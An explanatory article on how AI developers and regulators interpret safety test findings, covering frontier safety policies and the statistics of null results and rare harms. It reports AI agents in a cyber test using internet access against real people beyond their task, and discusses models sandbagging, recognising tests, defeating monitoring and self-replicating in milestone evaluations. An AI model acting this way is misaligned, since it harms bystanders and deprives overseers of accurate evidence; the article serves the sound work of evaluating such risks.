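# How AI developers and oversight bodies weigh positive and negative safety evaluation findings

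## What do safety tests report, and who acts on the results?

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers and outside bodies run on an AI model to learn whether it could cause serious harm, either through misuse or through its own conduct. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and on a few severe harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research or escape human control. Testing starts well before a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate precautions for research, internal use and release. At each stage, someone has to read the results and decide whether to go ahead, add protections, hold the model back or test more.

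Deciding how to act on the results was easy while models did badly on the tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* recounts how companies reasoned that an AI that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. Then models began to match experts on the quizzes. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes the easiest argument that the model is safe. Most of the disputes in this field stem from this problem.

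### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. One example is LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks published in July 2024. In one part, the model has to fix errors in the instructions for a laboratory experiment. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o1-preview got 75% of these tasks right in September 2024, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

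Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes careful prompting, giving the model tools, and sometimes further training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators use the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because better elicitation methods may be found later. In a review of its first year of testing under its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) lists evaluations that lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's ability to be low.

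A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Evaluators might build a scenario in which lying to the user would help the model reach its goal, and record whether it lies. In practice, a test of ability can also reveal a problem of conduct. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave AI agents internet access during a cyber capability test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people, well outside their task, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened its own security.

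Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons, and pays outsiders a bounty for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes building an automated attacker and comparing the jailbreaks it found with those the bounty hunters found between April and September 2026. In these tests, a refusal is the desired result. Other safeguard tests treat the model as the adversary. People devise ways for it to defeat the monitoring, and evaluators check whether it can carry them out.

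### Findings and errors

"Positive" is used in AI safety testing as it is in medicine, so a positive finding is bad news. It shows that a model has a dangerous capability or behaves dangerously. A null result means that testers looked for a danger and did not find it. A weak positive falls between the two, pointing towards danger but being small, statistically uncertain or only indirectly related to the harm.

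If evaluators miss a real danger, the company may release a model that helps someone kill people. If they raise a false alarm, the company delays an acceptable model or adds filters that block legitimate biologists. A stricter pass mark on any one test catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, so reducing both errors takes a better test. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high recall, meaning they catch most models that have reached a dangerous level, and high precision, meaning most of the models they flag have reached it.

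### From a score to a decision

Evaluators cannot ethically measure actual harm, for example by giving a model to a would-be poisoner, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that they think tracks the dangerous one. Anyone using the score must then judge what it shows about skill at the proxy task, whether that skill implies a real threat, and what decision the threat warrants.

A test score can overstate or understate what a model can do. Test questions that leaked into the training data inflate the score, while clumsy prompting, refusals or deliberate underperformance by the model lower it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, recommends phrasing each question in several ways, removing leaked questions and separating what a model cannot do from what it declines to do.

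Judging whether a model's skills amount to a threat is harder, and the forum describes three ways to do it. The easiest is to compare the new model with one already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology, it is probably acceptable too. A frontier model may have no suitable comparison, so evaluators look for a bottleneck, a skill whose absence stops most attackers. If experts believe that novices fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply it, the risk stays low. But the experts may be wrong about the bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids that assumption by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without. It provides the most direct evidence of the three methods but takes by far the longest.

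The step from threat to decision fails in a different way, because the standard is usually a phrase rather than a number. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This leaves open how much help counts as meaningful. OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but reaching one only signals that a model may be at the High level. The determination rests on a judgment of all the evidence, including how far the tests can be trusted.

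### Thresholds and if-then policies

OpenAI's "High" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of policies built on such thresholds in 2023, and OpenAI credits it with the proposal in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle that if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in biology that could help someone make weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

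OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA, an archive of AI policies, and Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework within months. Sixteen companies promised policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and seven contained a commitment to full elicitation. Magic and xAI had thresholds without that commitment. This is a weakness because a threshold gives little protection if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

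The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A model near a threshold does not clearly meet either condition. Anthropic has responded with precautionary classification, which means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold when nobody has confirmed this or ruled it out.

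These policies keep changing. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Google has added tracked tiers below its critical levels for some dangers, as Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reports. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, after a model called Astra came near the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the one above "High". (In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, the company concluded that the model had reached it.)

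### Who decides

The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold mostly work for the company that built it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the test results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming (a deliberate attempt to draw out dangerous behaviour) or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

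Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models impose much of the risk anyway. Google also decided for itself in September 2026 to withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

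Independent evaluators supply evidence and criticism. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic periodically assesses the danger from its models in a risk report. It must seek outside review when the report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's policy gives them no veto.

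The British government's testers have no veto either. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published the following month by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law that include the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to stop a developer.

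Developers still set their own risk thresholds under both California law and the European Union's code of practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. Companies that sign the EU code commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

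### One score, two readings

Suppose a company gives a new model 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. Each describes a failed experiment, and the model must say what went wrong. Human experts average 158 correct answers, or 79%. The model gets 164, or 82%. (The numbers are invented, though the test resembles the LAB-Bench task.)

One member of the company's safety group sees this result as evidence of danger. She argues that novices get stuck on troubleshooting, and that the model now does it as well as specialists a novice could never recruit. Better prompting might raise the score further. Her colleague calls the result inconclusive, first because the model's lead over the experts is small. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all the questions one might ask, the standard error of the model's 82% score is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 200, or about 2.7 percentage points.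 That puts the model's true rate between roughly 77% and 87%, a range that includes the experts' 79%.

This is his weakest argument because the threshold concerns help to novices, so it hardly matters whether the model beats the experts. If a novice with a search engine would score 40%, a model that scores 77% is nearly as worrying as one that scores 87%.

His argument is stronger on whether this skill amounts to a threat. The written questions describe the failure, while a novice at the bench has to notice it, describe it properly and carry out the repair by hand. OpenAI's own biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, and troubleshooting is only part of that process. The score also doesn't measure how much more a person gains from the model than from a textbook or an older model. He wants an uplift trial, which compares how well people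 do the task with and without the model's help.

One objection to such trials is that they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive one in a working laboratory and still found the evidence ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the studies finished.

Setting a numerical threshold in advance would not settle the matter. The model would have crossed an indicative threshold of 80% but not one of 85%, and under OpenAI's procedure the group could still order a deep dive in either case.

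They agree about the 164 correct answers but disagree about what needs proving. She is asking whether the company can still show that the model is below the threshold, which it can't do with this test. Nobody has shown that the model is above the threshold either, and that is the proof he is asking about. Anthropic reports being in this position with its real models, which pass most of the quick biology tests. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and has applied the safeguards anyway in such cases.

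## How much does a test show when it finds nothing?

When a safety test finds no danger, the danger may be absent, or the test may have been too small or too weak to find it. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), many safety cases assume that a model which does not show an ability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How much a null result supports that assumption can be partly calculated, and the support is sometimes stronger than critics of safety testing allow.

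### The rule of three

Suppose a tester sends a model n harmful requests and it refuses them all. Call p the true rate at which the model gives harmful answers to requests of this kind. If each request is an independent draw, the chance that one passes without harm is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. A model with a high p would rarely manage that. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance at 5%:

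(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the test would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

The rule became known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their keyhole operations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI models. Zero harms in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Zero in 2,100 puts it at 0.14%, or 1 in 701. The limit is much higher for very small tests. *Refuse,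 Decompose, Refresh* (2026) calculates, for a check on false alarms, that the true rate could still be 13.9% after 0 events in 20 trials.

Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm. At a rate of 0.57%, a million similar requests could lead to 5,700 harmful answers. A developer might accept that for crude insults, but not for working instructions to make a nerve agent.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent was known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Anyone who used the bound as an estimate would conclude that the new agent was twelve times as dangerous as the old one.

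Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what people already believe about the risk and update it. Starting from a belief centred on the old agent's 0.15%, they end up 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%. The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the starting belief. After ten clean trials, the 95% upper limit ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which of several supposedly neutral starting beliefs one picks. Engineers have the same problem with safety-critical software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the number of failure-free runs required varies with the assumptions made beforehand.

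### Null results against single harms

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should change a safety group's mind. It is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. The group multiplies its earlier odds of danger by this ratio to get its new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Kaur compares two specific rates, p1 for a dangerous model and p0 for an acceptable one. The chance of no harm in n prompts is (1 − p1)^n for the dangerous model and (1 − p0)^n for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio of a null result is:

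[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

If a dangerous model causes harm at a rate of 0.001 per prompt and an acceptable one at 0.0005, the dangerous model would pass a 520-prompt test without a single harm 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. Passing is therefore close to no evidence of safety. A group that thought danger as likely as not would lower its estimate of danger only from 50% to 44%.

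Now suppose that exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a harm. The chance of this is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). The n cancels when one rate's chance is divided by the other's, leaving:

(p1/p0) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n−1)

With the same rates, this comes to 1.54, and the group's estimate rises from 50% to 61%. One harmful response changes the estimate more than 520 refusals would have. At higher rates, the 520 refusals would change it more. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 prompts, with the dangerous rate always twice the acceptable rate.

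| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio, no harm | Likelihood ratio, one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If a dangerous model produces harm on 0.2% of prompts, the null result cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 1.7, while one harm raises them by a factor of only 1.2. The two results are equally strong at a rate of about 0.13%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. At that rate, a dangerous model would be expected to produce about 0.7 harms in 520 prompts, so seeing none is unremarkable. If the model were expected to produce five, seeing none would be surprising and therefore more informative. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

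Kaur sums this up by saying that a clean result can outweigh a single failure. That is true, but in the table's top two rows the single failure is itself evidence of safety, since its ratio is below 1. A dangerous model with a 1% rate would have produced about five harms and an acceptable one two or three, so a model that produced only one looks more like the acceptable one. Kaur puts the rate above which one harm becomes evidence of safety at twice the crossing rate. One harm therefore points towards danger, but counts for less than a null result would have, only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

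The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that a dangerous model causes harm at twice the rate of an acceptable one, which is why the last column never rises above 2. For a catastrophic harm, a developer might accept a rate of one in a million and worry about one in a thousand. Kaur's formula then gives a single harm in 520 prompts a likelihood ratio of about 595, while the null result's ratio is 0.59. The crossing rate rises to about 0.7%. For the worst harms, one real failure is therefore far stronger evidence than a clean test of this size. The reversal matters mostly for common harms, where developers are comparing models that differ only in degree.

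### How many prompts are enough

Kaur uses the same formula to calculate how large a test must be. If the acceptable rate is again half the dangerous one, reducing the odds of danger tenfold takes 458 clean prompts for a dangerous rate of 1%, 4,602 for 0.1% and 46,049 for 0.01%. The reduction to demand depends on the loss ratio, which compares the harm of releasing a dangerous model with that of delaying an acceptable one. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a null result cannot halve the odds of danger if the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%.

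Kaur also asks how often a test misses harmful behavior. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench without a single harm 59% of the time, and through StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or 299 if the true rate is 1%.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model's harm rate is below 1%. A test's power is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. Kaur calculates the power of eight public test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the results range from 14.9% for the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. AdvBench reaches 22.6% and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, 18.7%. Reaching the customary target of 80% would take 3,679 prompts for each model. By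 Kaur's count, seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to detect a 1% harm rate 95% of the time. A developer could therefore use one of them to show that its model's rate is below 1% and still be unable to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

These calculations consider only the size of the suites. XSTest's harmless prompts measure whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither set of questions produces the count of harmful answers that the calculations require. Kaur puts all eight suites on one scale because people cite them to support the same kind of claim.

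*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns the claim of absence into a formal test. The tester chooses a threshold rate and starts by assuming that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at least that often. The tester may conclude that the true rate is lower only if the results would be very improbable under that assumption. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the rate is below the threshold.

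For a 1% threshold and a 5% chance of error, zero successes in 299 trials are enough, which matches the rule of three. The tester can still make the claim after one success, but then needs 473 trials in total, or 628 after two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent relied on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

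Testing for more capabilities raises the risk of wrongly declaring one absent. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance of missing at least one can reach 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests has to meet a 0.5% standard, which raises the number of clean trials required from 299 to 528. Simes's is less strict. It ranks the results by strength and compares them with a rising scale of limits. A developer needs such a correction if it wants to rely on each "absent" verdict separately. If it will release the model only when all ten tests come out clean, the 5% standard is enough for the joint claim that all ten capabilities are absent, because any capability that is present would still have to be missed by its own test.

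Another proposal is to stop testing early. A tester who checks an ordinary test after every prompt and stops when the result looks good will clear too many dangerous models, because each check gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck. A sequential probability ratio test avoids this by fixing in advance how large or small the likelihood ratio must become before the tester stops. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) describes a version for finding unsafe machines. After each observation, the tester recalculates the ratio, declares the machine unsafe if the ratio has reached an upper limit, and otherwise takes another observation. Adding a lower limit lets the tester declare a machine acceptable too.

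Suppose the dangerous rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the tester will tolerate a 5% chance of error either way. Testing stops when the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable reaches about 19 or 1/19. Each clean prompt lowers the ratio by roughly 0.9%, and each harmful response multiplies it by ten. With no harmful responses, testing ends after 326 prompts. One harmful response adds about 254 clean prompts to the test, and two within the first 180 or so prompts are enough to declare the model dangerous. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 628 prompts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

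Testers can also save effort by focusing on the prompts whose outcomes are least certain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that this cut the number of model responses needed by 43–44% on tests of AI agents. It helped very little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them and the prompts were all about equally uncertain. The method therefore saves the least effort when harms are rare, which is when tests need to be largest.

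### Prompts that resemble one another

All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce hundreds of prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its paraphrases. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would measure the average rate equally well.

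Even weak correlation between prompts can sharply reduce a test's effective sample size. If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, and AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, 2,400 responses came from 120 prompts and carried as much information as about 407 independent responses. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has an effective sample of about 130, a fortieth of its nominal size. Accounting for this widens the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to distinguish its three leading models.

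*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that putting the effective sample size into the rule of three can give the wrong answer, because the effective sample size describes how precisely a test measures an average and does not determine the chance of seeing no harm. Suppose a tester runs many prompts from a single template, where the average harm rate across templates is 10% and the correlation is 0.1. If every template carries some risk, enough prompts will eventually produce a harm. But the average and correlation are the same if 47% of templates never produce harm and the rest do so 19% of the time. A tester who has picked one of the harmless templates will never see harm, however many prompts they run. For a very long test, the effective sample size gives a 35% chance of seeing no harm, but the true chance is zero in the first case and 47% in the second. Kaur also treats the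 substitution as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Readers cannot make any correction if a report does not state what it counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of the prompts. That implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones, so nobody can work out the rate that users would face.

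The problem is most severe in an adaptive campaign, where an expert trying to break a model's safeguards reads each reply before choosing the next attack. If she tries a hundred prompts and fails, Kaur counts that as one trial, because each prompt depends on the ones before it and all of them depend on her skill and ideas. If she misjudges where the weakness lies, all hundred may miss it. For each further trial, another person or an automated attacker with a fresh random seed has to start from the beginning without her notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting the prompts separately.

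### Whether the model can do it at all

For many of the gravest dangers, people want to know whether a model can do something at all, rather than how often it does it. A rate of one in ten thousand is small for a chatbot's accidental mistakes, but a model that has produced a working design for a pathogen even once has the ability, and an attacker can keep trying.

One reproduced success, if it is real, shows that the model has the ability. Kaur gives its likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test would report such a success for a model without the ability, perhaps because of a grading mistake. If ε is 5%, the odds that the model has the ability rise twentyfold. Repeating the success and checking the output by other means reduce ε further. Failures elsewhere, however many, don't cancel the result, because a model that can do something may well fail at it most of the time.

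Estimating ε raises the zero-events problem again when the test has never given a false alarm. Winkler and colleagues faced this in a newborn screening programme for a disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. After about 13,000 correct negatives, the first baby to test positive was the daughter of one of the authors. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. The seemingly cautious upper bound therefore cut her estimated risk to about a third. A safety team that assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for its own grader would discount real findings in the same way.

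A null result is much weaker evidence about ability. Kaur at first puts its likelihood ratio at about 1, regardless of the number of prompts, because a capable model may show the ability so rarely that its absence means little. That is true for a fixed list of prompts that seldom brings the ability out, but Kaur's more general formula shows that it isn't true for testers who are good at bringing it out. The formula replaces p1 with the chance that a testing procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, and p0 with the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one.

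In an example with figures Kaur invented for illustration, an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds of danger fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark whose prompts each succeed at a rate of 0.001 against dangerous models and 0.0005 against acceptable ones would need about 4,400 prompts, all unsuccessful, to lower the odds as much as this single campaign. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. An attack success rate alone therefore does not show how much a null result lowers the odds, since the rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases.

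Testers can estimate that 90% by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. If the procedure cannot find the ability there, failing to find it in a new model is no evidence that the new model lacks it. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of a technique for changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, reports its positive controls before its negative findings because it considers a negative audit "uninterpretable" until the test has been shown to be passable. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

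Estimating a campaign's success rate also takes many attempts on control models. If a campaign finds the ability in all of ten independent attempts, the exact form of the rule of three shows only that its success rate is probably at least 74%. If the campaign succeeds against 74% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure lowers the odds of danger by a factor of about 3.5. With a 90% success rate against dangerous models, the factor would be nine. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone has to know that those models are acceptable.

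*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) ran into these limits. Its testers tried to identify models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability. The paper gives no detection rates because the study had only ten test models and one team of testers. It also warns that some of its controls, which revealed their ability when given a password, might reveal it more easily than a model that had come to hide it on its own. A new model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, may likewise hide an ability that the control model showed freely.

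Successful positive controls do not make up for a test that is too small. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of how sound relates to emotion, found nothing in its analysis of individual listeners even though its positive controls had worked. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The study better addressed the separate concern that its instruments were not sensitive enough. Removing interference from the measurements made a known effect easier to see, but the effect it was looking for still did not grow. AI evaluators could similarly show that a better prompting method raises scores on a control task while the dangerous ability still does not appear.

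The UK's AI Security Institute has outlined how to argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability. It wants the test results accompanied by reasons to think the tests were sufficient, such as evidence that evaluators guarded against sandbagging and poor elicitation. The institute considers this argument good for systems of low ability, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold.

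### Many attempts at a long task

Some dangers arise only if an AI agent succeeds at a long series of steps. To copy itself to another computer, for example, an agent would have to find a machine, gain access, install its software and start running. Such an agent almost never completes every step in a test, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used four milestones, with ten unguided attempts at each. Two of Google's Gemini models failed all forty attempts, and the researchers put the chance of completing the whole task in a single attempt below 1 in 2,700.

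In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine what those forty failures imply for an agent that keeps trying. If the success rate is the same at every milestone, the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The implications for such an agent depend on what it loses when it fails.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts (each a try at one milestone) is roughly B × p^4. The forty failures then limit the chance of completion to below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the successes need not be consecutive, and the chance is closer to (B × p)^4/24 when the numbers are small. The same forty failures then limit the chance to below 1%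 for only ten attempts. An agent that can save files and keep using an account it has opened is closer to this second case.

Both figures assume that the success rate at a milestone never rises above the rate in the test, whatever has happened before. That assumption fails if one hidden fact, such as an unpatched flaw in the target's software, decides every attempt, because an agent that passes one milestone will then pass the next one too. The chance of passing both is then the same as the chance of passing one. If the milestones were independent, it would be the square of that chance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite research showing that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

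### From test prompts to real use

Even a very large test covers only prompts like the ones in it. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that is harmful only on certain requests, which make up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. The test finds no harm, but the model is harmful nearly all the time in practice. Without some reason to think the test resembles real use, a null result puts no upper limit on the harm rate outside the test.

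Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the users' requests. This shows that the benchmarks differ from ordinary conversation, as their designers intended, but not how closely they resemble the requests of someone planning an attack. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

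*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, deals with a milder version of the problem. According to Executive Gov, the paper distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different calculations. The rule of three gives a bound for the wider population, including questions that nobody asked, but only if the tester drew the sample from that population at random. Benchmark developers seldom do that.

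The harm rates in the calculations are assumptions as well. Kaur took them from sparse published estimates and used the same ones for every suite. Hardly anyone has measured how often a model would help with biological or nuclear weapons, and Kaur does not claim to know whether the rate is too low for any feasible test. The likelihood ratios also compare two exact rates, but a real model could have any rate. To cover the whole range, a safety group would have to judge before the test how probable each rate was, and the answer would depend on that judgment, as it did for the contrast agent.

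When harmful events are too rare to count, testers can measure something more common. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, who also flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and can make it feasible to test a category. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how probable a harmful answer is for each test request, even when the model does not give one. It then uses the most dangerous requests in a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst request would be among the far larger number a model meets in use. This estimate assumes that the pattern among those extreme requests continues beyond the test and that future requests resemble past ones. The paper expresses hope that this holds for many kinds of risk, and suggests small trial releases to collect realistic requests. An attacker who invents a new approach would break the second assumption.

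## How strong must evidence be when the two errors differ in cost?

A safety group can use a likelihood ratio to decide how far to move its estimate of a model's danger, but not how low that estimate must be before release. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model and how bad it would be to hold back an acceptable one. A group that considers the first mistake far worse than the second should sometimes hold back a model that is probably safe.

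### The decision rule

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from these two costs. Releasing is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of waiting:

P(dangerous) × cost of a dangerous release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by the cost of a dangerous release leaves the odds of danger on the left. The right side becomes 1/L, where L is the loss ratio:

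odds of danger ≤ 1/L

Since the new odds are the prior odds (those held before the test) times the likelihood ratio, a null result justifies release only if:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

Suppose a regulator thinks a dangerous release would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and that the model is as likely to be dangerous as not. L is 100 and the prior odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or less. If a dangerous model again causes harm on one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable one half as often, it takes 9,204 harmless responses in a row to reach 0.01. A regulator who started with a 10% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 9, would need a ratio of 0.09 or less, which takes about 4,800 harmless responses in a row. The table gives the number of harmless responses needed for other prior odds, using Kaur's formula and the same harm rates.

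| Chance of danger before the test | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,993 | 13,595 | 18,197 |
| 50% | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 10% | 211 | 4,813 | 9,414 |
| 1% | none | 21 | 4,622 |

Making L ten times larger adds about 4,600 prompts, because the required number of prompts grows with the logarithm of L. People who disagree moderately about costs may therefore still agree on roughly how large a test should be. Making the harm rates ten times smaller multiplies the required number by ten, to 92,097 prompts for L = 100 and even odds.

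The prior can matter more. With L at 100, a developer that starts out 99% sure its model is acceptable could release it after 21 harmless responses. An outsider who starts at 50% would need 9,204, even though both apply the same rule to the same costs. No safety test measures the prior. The developer may have good private reasons for its confidence, or it may just be optimistic.

The losses are also open to dispute, since they depend on who is counted. A delay hurts the company, while most victims of an engineered pathogen would have no connection to it, so a company that counts only its own losses will use too small an L. But a delay also hurts patients who would have benefited from research done with the model. Kaur wants evaluators to publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their standard so that readers can substitute their own.

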